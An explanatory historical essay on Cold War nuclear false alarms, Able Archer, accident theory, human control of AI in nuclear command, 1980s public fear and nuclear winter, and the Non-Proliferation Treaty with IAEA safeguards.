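NORAD's computers constantly sent other command centres messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero. In 1980 a small computer that prepared these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May false numbers appeared for six seconds and nobody acted. In *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described the longer alarm of 3 June to President Carter.

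| Minutes after the first false number | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | The command sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that have supposedly already landed |
| Between 12 and 32 | Senior officers confer, the Pacific Command launches its airborne command post, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
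| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command cancels its alert |

The duty officers suspected an error from the start. The same screens carried signals from the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and the numbers differed between commands. NORAD's screens never showed the false attack because they got their data by a different route.

Technicians changed the program to catch the fault, but it came back on 6 June. Bomber crews started their engines again, and this time the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and opened permanent voice lines between the command centres. The Pentagon blamed a worn-out chip that cost 46 cents, but Brown told Carter that NORAD could not reproduce the suspected chip's failure in tests.

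Brown expected more false alarms but thought people would stop them. He assured Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." That confidence was reasonable in peacetime. Suppose the system produces three serious false alarms a year, and the chance of a real surprise attack is one in a thousand a year. A warning is then about 3,000 times more likely to be false than real. But if a crisis raises the chance of attack to 5% in a particular week, while the chance of a false alarm that week is about 6%, an officer who sees a warning faces nearly even odds that it is real. The officer would find it far harder to dismiss than in June 1980, even with the same screens and procedures.

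### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on watch at the centre that received data from Oko, a Soviet satellite system about a year old. Oko reported the launch of an American ICBM, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new system.

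Soviet radars could not check the report until any missiles rose above the horizon. Petrov later said he had to wait 23 minutes to be sure. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Engineers revised the software and arranged to compare such signals with those from a satellite in a different orbit.

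Petrov's reasoning was sensible but less reliable than the American checks. He rejected the warning because the attack looked too small. The false attack of November 1979 had the size and pattern expected of a real one, so anyone using his reasoning would have believed it.

Petrov did not control any missiles, so the claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles notes that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's judgement at once, and he takes this as evidence that Soviet commanders did not expect an American attack. Miles may be right, but the commanders may also have distrusted the satellites as much as Petrov did. Either way, if Petrov had vouched for the warning, Soviet leaders would have had less than 25 minutes to find the mistake.

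### Able Archer

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised requesting, approving and ordering the use of nuclear weapons. The United States was about to put new missiles in Europe, and Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people. Many books describe the exercise as the closest the world had come to nuclear war since 1962, because Soviet leaders supposedly thought it was cover for a real attack.

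The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in 1990, reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. The board had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviet Union, and concluded that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger". It criticised American intelligence agencies for telling President Reagan in 1984, with great confidence, that Soviet talk of war was propaganda.

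The board's strongest evidence concerned Soviet aircraft. On the evening of 2 November, Soviet air divisions in East Germany received orders to arm a squadron of fighter-bombers in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness, which meant at least 108 aircraft if every regiment complied. Another American report, which arrived weeks later, described an alert in the Soviet air army in Poland that included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, knew only about East Germany at the time and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces his later account, in which he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the rest.

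Miles found little evidence of alarm in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. Before the exercise, an East German military report described the script and explained that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise, although it had held an emergency meeting about the airliner.

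The story of a panic in Moscow comes mostly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He linked Able Archer to RYaN, a Soviet project to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Miles shows that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that its designers did not finalize its list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Gordievsky knew nothing about the air alert, so his account and the American reports about the aircraft do not confirm each other.

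The alert ended on 9 November, just as the script reached the use of nuclear weapons. Officers who feared a disguised attack should have been most nervous then, so the end date supports Miles. The start date is more ambiguous. Perroots and British intelligence dated the start of the exercise to 2 or 3 November, which makes the alert look like a direct response. But the National Security Archive's *War Scare* (2017) cites an Air Force report to dispute the common claim that the exercise ran from 2 to 11 November, and Miles dates it to 7 to 11 November. In that case, the alert may have been a response to the larger manoeuvres before the exercise, to messages sent in preparation for it, or to the Soviet national holiday on 7 November.

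Miles's evidence has gaps too. The most relevant Soviet military and KGB files are still closed, and Moscow did not tell its allies everything. Retired generals have a personal stake in denying that they were afraid. The National Security Archive points out that a confidential Soviet military journal carried a complaint in February 1984 that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell from preparation for real aggression. The archive also reported in November 2025 that the State Department had quietly deleted Perroots's account from its official history, after courts upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original document.

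There is good evidence that some Soviet air units armed themselves unusually heavily, but almost none that Soviet leaders considered striking first. Perroots worried that the United States would answer the Soviet alert with its own, giving each side real preparations to react to, and this was probably the main danger. In its reply to him, the CIA conceded that another officer in his position might have recommended an American alert. It also noted that Soviet strategic forces outside those air units had not joined the Soviet alert, which suggests that Europe was still several steps from war.

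### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex.

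Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, took a more hopeful view after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Their high-reliability theory holds that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few accidents, provided leaders put safety first, build in backups, let people on the spot make decisions, and learn from mistakes.

Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He regarded this as a hard test for Perrow's theory, since no organisation had more money, discipline or reason to be careful. But he found many more close calls in the files than he had expected, and safety measures had caused some of them. For example, the bomber that crashed near Thule was flying there to help prevent false alarms, and the false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 came from software used to test the system.

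Goldsboro also fits Perrow's theory well, because a single event defeated several safeguards that had seemed separate. The false alarms give high-reliability theory more support. Independent satellites and radars exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, and Petrov and Perroots both used their own judgement well. NORAD also learned something from the 1979 alarm, since it launched no fighters in June 1980.

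The absence of a nuclear explosion is weak evidence for either theory, because Perrow expected disasters to be rare even in bad systems and forty-odd years is a short trial. How well the organisations learned is a better test, and by that test Sagan's case is strong. The Air Force kept flying hydrogen bombs around the clock for seven years after Goldsboro, and NORAD's first repair in June 1980 failed after three days. Sagan thought that blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician let officials avoid asking whether the warning system was badly designed. Secrecy made that question easier to avoid. Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" but would make its repairs with as little publicity as possible.

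Sagan's method may make the forces look worse than they were, because accidents are documented in detail while errors caught in time usually go unrecorded. His sources are also almost entirely American. Even so, the Air Force did not learn quickly from Goldsboro, although high-reliability theory predicts that an organisation will do so after such a frightening accident.

### Keeping people in the decision

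Brown relied on people to catch the computers' mistakes. The Soviet Union came to rely somewhat less on people in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an American strike had killed the leadership. If the system lost contact with the leaders and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles.

Artificial intelligence has revived the question of what role people should play. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to how the command interprets data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Brookings argues that a machine trained on Cold War doctrine might have started a war in 1962 or 1983, though it concedes that a very good one might have advised restraint. The argument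 is speculative and relies partly on the account of Able Archer that Miles disputes.

In the American false alarms, officers caught the errors by comparing the computers' summary with separate signals from satellites and radars. If an AI system merges all the signals into a single assessment, the person who must approve it may have nothing independent to check it against. People under pressure also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement.

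In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no definitions or means of verification. In July 2026 Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome urging governments to prevent the reckless use of AI in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) supports the appeal and calls a "human in the loop" necessary but insufficient. It recommends that the nuclear powers make a formal, preferably binding, commitment to human control and discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear use. It also recommends that they abandon plans for rapid retaliation, so that people would have more time to find an error.

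The Arms Control Association points out that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions on how each would put human control into practice. Without an agreed definition, a government could claim to have kept human control even if a person merely approves a decision that a machine has prepared.

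## Mass fear in the 1980s: the Freeze movement, The Day After and nuclear winter

In the early 1980s most Americans did not expect to survive a nuclear war, and many thought one fairly likely. In June 1982 several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, gathered in New York to demand a halt to the arms race. In November 1983 up to 100 million people watched The Day After, a television film about the destruction of Kansas City, and a month later five scientists warned that smoke from burning cities might freeze much of the world. Reagan began his presidency with a large military build-up, but in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. Public fear contributed to that change, along with other factors, but was probably not the main reason for it.

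### Who expected a war

*Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects the results of some 200 polls since 1944 that asked Americans whether they expected another world war. Expectations of war rose with the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, the Korean War in 1950, the Hungarian and Suez crises in 1956 and the Berlin crisis in 1961. Pollsters almost stopped asking after 1963, and there are virtually no figures for the Cuban missile crisis.

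The changes in this series are more informative than the levels, because small differences in wording moved the answers a great deal. In 1976 one survey asked half its sample about a "war" within ten years and the other half about a "world war". 57% expected a war, and 43% expected a world war. When another pollster in the 1940s offered "a fairly good chance to avoid it" as an alternative answer, fewer people expected a war within 25 or 30 years than expected one within ten under the usual wording.

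The table adds figures from *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, and from The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear War Poll* (1981).

| Date | People asked | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 1950s | Americans | Chance of another world war | One in two, on average |
| 1976 | Americans | World war within ten years? | 43% expected one |
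| 1981 | 182 Harvard undergraduates | Nuclear war in your lifetime? | 39% said yes |
| Early 1980s | Pittsburgh residents | Chance of nuclear war in your lifetime | One in three, on average |
| Early 1980s | Chicago residents | Chance of nuclear war in your lifetime | One in two, on average |

These figures show no clear rise in the expectation of war, though the survey questions differ too much to rule one out. Someone who puts the chance of war at one in three might well answer "no" to the Harvard question. Americans' expectations of surviving a war changed much more. About 40% rated their own chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by the early 1980s. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would prevent heavy damage or protect the country completely.

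Fiske found that people nevertheless worried about nuclear war only occasionally. Their answers implied about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, and most people would be very upset if a doctor gave them those odds. But the typical adult did not write to a politician, join an organisation or sign a petition. Fiske pointed out that most people do little about politics in general, and that there was no evidence they expected their actions to make a difference on this issue.

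### Studying frightened children

Children reported more fear than adults, but the early studies of them had serious weaknesses. In the early 1960s the psychologist Sibylle Escalona asked about 300 children how the world might be different in ten years. She did not mention war, but roughly 70% of them brought up nuclear weapons or war. Between 1978 and 1980 the psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack surveyed more than 1,000 American pupils, asking what the word "nuclear" brought to mind and whether nuclear advances had affected their plans for marriage, children or the future. Many pupils described destruction and doubted that they had much of a future.

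Michael Newcomb tried to measure such fears more systematically with his Nuclear Attitudes Questionnaire of 1986. He asked 722 young adults how far they agreed with 15 statements, for instance that the threat of nuclear war depressed them or made them reluctant to have a child. The more anxious respondents also reported more depression, more drug use and less satisfaction with life. But five of the 15 items were about nuclear power stations, so the total score did not measure only fear of war. The direction of cause is also unclear. As Fiske notes of similar findings, fear of war may make people vulnerable, or already vulnerable people may focus on the nuclear threat.

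In 1985 Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn attacked this research in a magazine article, *Terrorizing Children*, accusing researchers and left-wing activists of planting the fear by asking about it. The criticism of leading questions applies well to Beardslee and Mack, whose questions to pupils used the word "nuclear", but not to Escalona's question. Beardslee and Mack had not chosen their pupils at random, and Escalona's sample was also unrepresentative. *Adolescents and the threat of nuclear war* (Beardslee and Mack, 1983) discusses the difficulties of such research. The psychiatrist Robert Coles thought the anxious children came mostly from well-off families with few material worries, though other researchers found no link with class.

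A better test comes from national surveys that asked pupils in their last year of high school how often they worried about a list of problems, including nuclear war, crime and drugs. The share of young men who often worried about nuclear war roughly quadrupled between 1976 and 1982, to about three in ten. Researchers therefore did not invent the fear, but most of these pupils did not worry often. There is much less evidence that the fear did lasting harm. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed the same surveys and found that concern about nuclear war was rarely associated with poor mental health, although despair about it was.

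### The Freeze

In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. The idea was easy to understand and gave people something to do. In March 1982 about 160 town meetings in Vermont endorsed it. A rally in New York followed on 12 June, during a United Nations session on disarmament. That November voters in nine states considered a freeze, and eight approved it.

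The campaign needed to change few minds. Fiske reports that 77% of Americans supported a mutual freeze, with little difference by age, sex, income or education, and that support for the idea had held steady since 1945. Most people did not want the United States to stop alone. Forsberg and other organisers turned this old and fairly passive opinion into votes.

Reagan objected that a freeze would preserve Soviet advantages, especially the new missiles aimed at Western Europe, and leave Moscow no reason to accept reductions. A freeze would also have been hard to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but could not see whether a factory was making warheads. A strict ban on production might have delayed the replacement of older bombs that lacked modern safety devices. But a freeze would have stopped both countries from deploying more of the accurate missiles best suited to a first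 strike.

The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982, then passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983. By then it had so many amendments that members could support it without giving up much. Three weeks later the House released money for the MX, a new ICBM with ten warheads. The Senate set the freeze aside by 58 votes to 40 that October.

The campaign failed to win a freeze, but it made appearing uninterested in arms control politically risky. In May 1982, as the movement grew quickly, Reagan proposed deep cuts in long-range missiles. The cuts would have fallen mostly on the large land-based missiles that the Soviet Union relied on, so a quick agreement was unlikely. At that stage, public pressure probably affected what the administration said more than what it was willing to give up.

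### A hundred million viewers

ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. The film follows families, students and a doctor in and around Kansas City before and after a Soviet attack, and most of the survivors are dying by the end. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts the audience at over 80 million, while *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* (Lowry) puts it at more than 100 million. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of news coverage that made the broadcast a national event.

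Crossen and colleagues telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before it and some after. They found hardly any shift in attitudes towards the arms race, though many people had expected a large one, perhaps partly because people had been reading about the film for weeks, so any effect of the publicity on their views came before the first call. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, partly avoided this problem by surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They disputed the impression from opinion polls that the film had little effect, and looked at whether nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. Both can change even if views on weapons policy don't. But their design cannot separate the film's effects from those of the publicity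 and televised debate around it.

The film also came after the worst of the fear. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, finds that the expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and suggests that the public may have reached a "saturation point".

### What changed Reagan's mind?

Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 10 October, more than a month before the public. He wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Lowry goes further and writes that it "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War.

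Reagan's diary is good evidence that the film upset him but weaker evidence that it changed his policy. In the same entry he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war, a conclusion he could have reached before seeing the film. New American missiles arrived in West Germany on schedule, three days after the broadcast, and the Soviet delegates walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe.

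Reagan did change his tone, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the interests that ordinary Americans and Russians shared. He had other reasons for this besides the film and the Freeze. Intelligence reports were beginning to suggest that Able Archer had alarmed Moscow, and he faced an election that November. His military build-up was well under way, so he could say he was negotiating from strength. Secretary of State George Shultz had been urging him to talk to the Soviet leadership since early 1983, and had arranged a private meeting with Ambassador Dobrynin in February 1983, eight months before Reagan saw the film. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years, and in March 1983 he announced a missile defence research programme that he hoped would make them obsolete.

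The change of tone did not produce an agreement. Talks resumed only in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and Gorbachev made most of the concessions that led to the 1987 treaty. Public fear was probably not the main cause of the treaty, since fear was greatest in 1982 and 1983. More plausibly, it made negotiation popular at home and strengthened Reagan's inclination towards it, but he still needed a Soviet leader who would make a deal.

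### From a burning city to a failed harvest

In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires started by a nuclear war would produce enormous amounts of smoke. In *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* in December 1983, Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan worked out what the smoke might do to the climate.

The flash of a nuclear explosion ignites whatever will burn over a wide area, and the blast starts more fires by breaking gas pipes and scattering fuel. If there is plenty of fuel and little wind, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a powerful column of hot air at its centre that carries soot upwards. Rain soon washes out soot that stays below about 12 kilometres. Above that height there is almost no rain, and sunlight warms the dark particles, which makes them rise further. They can spread around the world and stay up for years.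 Less sunlight then reaches the surface, so land cools quickly and oceans cool more slowly. Rainfall drops because less water evaporates, and crops fail from cold, drought or a growing season that is too short.

Scientists describe the thickness of such a smoke layer by its optical depth. If the sun is overhead, the share of sunlight that passes straight through a layer of optical depth *d* is *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>:

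optical depth 2: *e*<sup>−2</sup> = 14%

optical depth 4: *e*<sup>−4</sup> = 2%

The first layer of smoke therefore blocks most of the sunlight, and doubling it blocks only another 12 percentage points. This is why the 1983 paper suggested that a fairly small war might be enough to cause a nuclear winter. In its main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to about −20°C after a month, according to *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024). The 1983 paper also calculated that as little as 100 megatons exploded over major cities could produce an optical depth above 2 for weeks and freezing temperatures for months. The American war plan of 1961 called for 78 times that yield.

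Carl Sagan (1983) concluded that the world's long-range arsenals should shrink to a small percentage of their size. Nuclear winter also affected deterrence. In Schelling's terms, it lowers the value of a successful surprise attack, because a country that destroyed its enemy without suffering retaliation might still starve. The Pentagon did not want to rely on this. In its 1985 report to Congress, it wrote that "we cannot lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope", and that nobody could know how the prospect would affect Soviet leaders in a crisis. It had good reason for caution, because an attack on missile silos far from any city would burn much less fuel than an attack on cities, so an attacker might hope to avoid the worst of the cold.

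The 1983 calculation was crude. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, which left out the winds and the warmth of the oceans, and it modeled poorly how rain removes soot. Some of the better models later in the 1980s gave milder results. But Scouras and colleagues describe a 2008 simulation of a large war that used modern modeling tools and still produced cooling of 7 to 8°C lasting for years.

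In 2022 climate and crop scientists calculated how many people might starve after wars that put different amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Killed directly | Starved by the end of the second year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
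| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China. Three or four years after that last war, crops would provide about 90% fewer calories. The estimates assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half the grain now fed to animals. If food were shared equally across the world, households wasted none and people ate all the animals' grain, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The death tolls therefore depend on how governments behave as well as on the weather, and on the amounts of soot in the first column, which the scientists took from earlier work.

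### How high does the soot go?

Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory challenged those amounts in 2018 in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, which modelled the fires from 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs in India and Pakistan. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got roughly the same cooling as earlier studies. But when they simulated the fires, the fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, and nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather would remove it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

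Alan Robock and other scientists behind the earlier estimates replied that Los Alamos had assumed too little fuel and too much wind for a firestorm to form. They added that the simulation was too short and ignored the heat released when water condenses in smoke clouds, which would push soot higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists agreed that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete. They tried a range of fuel loads and conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research. They also pointed out that their simulation had turned all the fuel into soot, which is more than a real fire would produce. That sets an upper limit on the amount of soot but not on how high it rises, because a fire with more fuel burns hotter and sends its smoke higher.

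A second weapons laboratory, Livermore, then ran its own simulation. The soot rose higher than in the Los Alamos simulation and cooled the climate more, but the cooling ended sooner than Robock's group had predicted. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 provide some real evidence. Sunlight heated their smoke, which rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. But those fires put up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the table, so they are better evidence that soot can rise and persist than for the quantities simulated.

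Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own. It found the largest uncertainties in how cities burn and how people respond to shortages, the first and last steps of the process, and noted that errors accumulate at every step between them. It proposed that future studies use realistic wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, as well as a single detonation, and that different groups run their models on the same cases. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) describes scientists as still divided.

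The disagreement matters most for small wars. If Los Alamos is right, a war between India and Pakistan would be a regional catastrophe with little effect on harvests elsewhere. A war between the largest powers would burn many more cities, some probably dense enough for firestorms. Even if it sent up only a tenth of the 150 million tonnes of soot in the table, that would be close to the amount in the second row, where more than 900 million people starve. Severe cooling after a large war on cities is therefore a serious possibility, though nobody can yet give it a reliable probability.

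### Fear in 2025 and 2026

Recent polls show levels of fear comparable to those of the early 1980s. In a poll of 1,148 Americans that began on 30 October 2025, YouGov found that 46% thought the United States was likely to get into a nuclear war within ten years. About two-thirds worried about experiencing one themselves, roughly the same share as in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. Stallard (2026) reports in *The new nuclear terror* that later in 2022 the CIA put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon at 50% if its retreat in Ukraine continued. In Britain, 53% now expect a world war within five to ten years, 12 points more than a year earlier, according to UnHerd (2026).

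Mueller's warning about wording applies to any comparison with the Cold War, but the partisan divide that has since appeared is too large for wording to explain. Fiske found that Americans of different political views felt much the same about nuclear war. In 2025, 57% of Democrats thought one likely, compared with 37% of Republicans. Some of that gap probably reflects distrust of the president, since 88% of Democrats had little or no confidence in Donald Trump's decisions about nuclear weapons.

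The YouGov poll came six days after Netflix released Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*. In the film, a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago, American interceptors miss it, and the president has minutes to decide whether to retaliate. *The Day After* was mostly about survivors' suffering, while Bigelow's film ends before the audience learns what the president does or whether the missile explodes. The poll results don't suggest that the film made people more afraid, but the poll was not designed to test this. Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume at almost the same time.

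The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets each year to show how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe, stood at three minutes to midnight in 1984. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved it to 85 seconds, the closest ever. The clock is a poor guide to the risk of nuclear war because since 2007 the experts have also considered climate change and other dangers. Even when it covered only nuclear risk, it did not follow events closely, and it stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

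Support for limits on nuclear weapons is as broad as it was in the 1980s. As the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, 91% of registered voters wanted a new agreement to maintain or reduce the limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*. The group campaigns for such agreements and helped pay for the poll, but the majority is too large for that to explain it. So far this support has not produced a movement on the scale of the Freeze.

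## Stopping the spread: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970, and thought there could be as many as 25 later in the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the original four, and South Africa built bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 probably deserves only part of the credit it often gets for this small number.

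### An unequal bargain

The treaty divides its members into two groups. The nuclear-weapon states are the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Non-nuclear members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to give such weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those with the technology are supposed to share it. Under Article VI, all members also promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

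The treaty took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Indian officials have called the treaty "nuclear apartheid" because it gives permanent privileges to countries that happened to test nuclear weapons early.

Many members also resent the inequality. The non-nuclear states' promise took effect at once and inspectors check it, while Article VI has no deadline and no inspectors. The treaty was originally due to run for 25 years, and the non-nuclear states had some leverage because they could threaten to let it lapse, until they agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. The treaty still benefits them whatever the five nuclear states do, since most countries have more to fear from a neighbour's bomb than from a distant superpower's.

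### From promoting reactors to inspecting them

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for use in medicine, farming and power stations. The IAEA opened in Vienna in 1957. It was supposed to spread peaceful nuclear technology and make sure that countries did not use its help to build weapons.

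Promoting peaceful nuclear technology sometimes made the inspectors' job harder. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in 1967. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Governments own the mines and plants that the IAEA inspects, whereas the American consultants of 1946 wanted an international authority to own them. Early inspections covered only particular reactors or shipments, often because the supplier insisted on inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended inspections to all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons.

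### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. A government first declares its material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant, so that inspectors can work out where someone might remove material unnoticed.

The operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

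The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant rarely matches its records exactly, because every measurement has some error. A large plant that extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms of it a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms. That is ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, 8 kilograms, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

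| Material | Significant quantity | How soon inspectors aim to detect a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA's plutonium threshold allows for some waste in manufacture. Critics have long argued that the agency's thresholds are too high because a skilled designer could build a bomb with less material.

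Because accounts alone could miss several bombs' worth of plutonium, inspectors also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, and a camera records anyone moving it. As long as both are intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. They call this "continuity of knowledge". If they lose it, they have to find and measure everything again.

Inspectors compare a government's records with its stock of nuclear material and measure a random sample. If the government has replaced four of 100 canisters with dummies, checking 20 gives a 60% chance of finding at least one dummy. Checking 50 raises the chance to 94%.

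Inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own nuclear material for weapons. They report to the IAEA's board of 35 countries, which can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto.

### What the accounts left out

Iraq belonged to the treaty from the start. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered. One of the programme's methods, which used giant electromagnets, came from the wartime American bomb project, and Western experts had thought it obsolete. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when inspectors photographed lorries carrying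 the equipment away.

Iraq's nuclear material accounts had balanced because they left out the secret plants. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections of suspicious sites, but it had little information about where to look and was not in the habit of making such requests.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their ordinary safeguards agreements. A government that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, the machines most countries now use to enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places with no declared material, often at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment. About 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. It makes an enrichment plant much harder to hide, but inspectors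 still need a clue to its location, and governments can refuse to adopt the protocol.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa had built six uranium bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk had them dismantled, and in 1991 the country joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state. De Klerk first publicly admitted in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. Inspectors went through years of production records to check that the declared uranium matched what the enrichment plant could have made. They could do this largely because the government wanted them to succeed.

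North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, so in 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had raised the alarm thirteen years before the test, but other governments could not agree on an acceptable way to stop North Korea.

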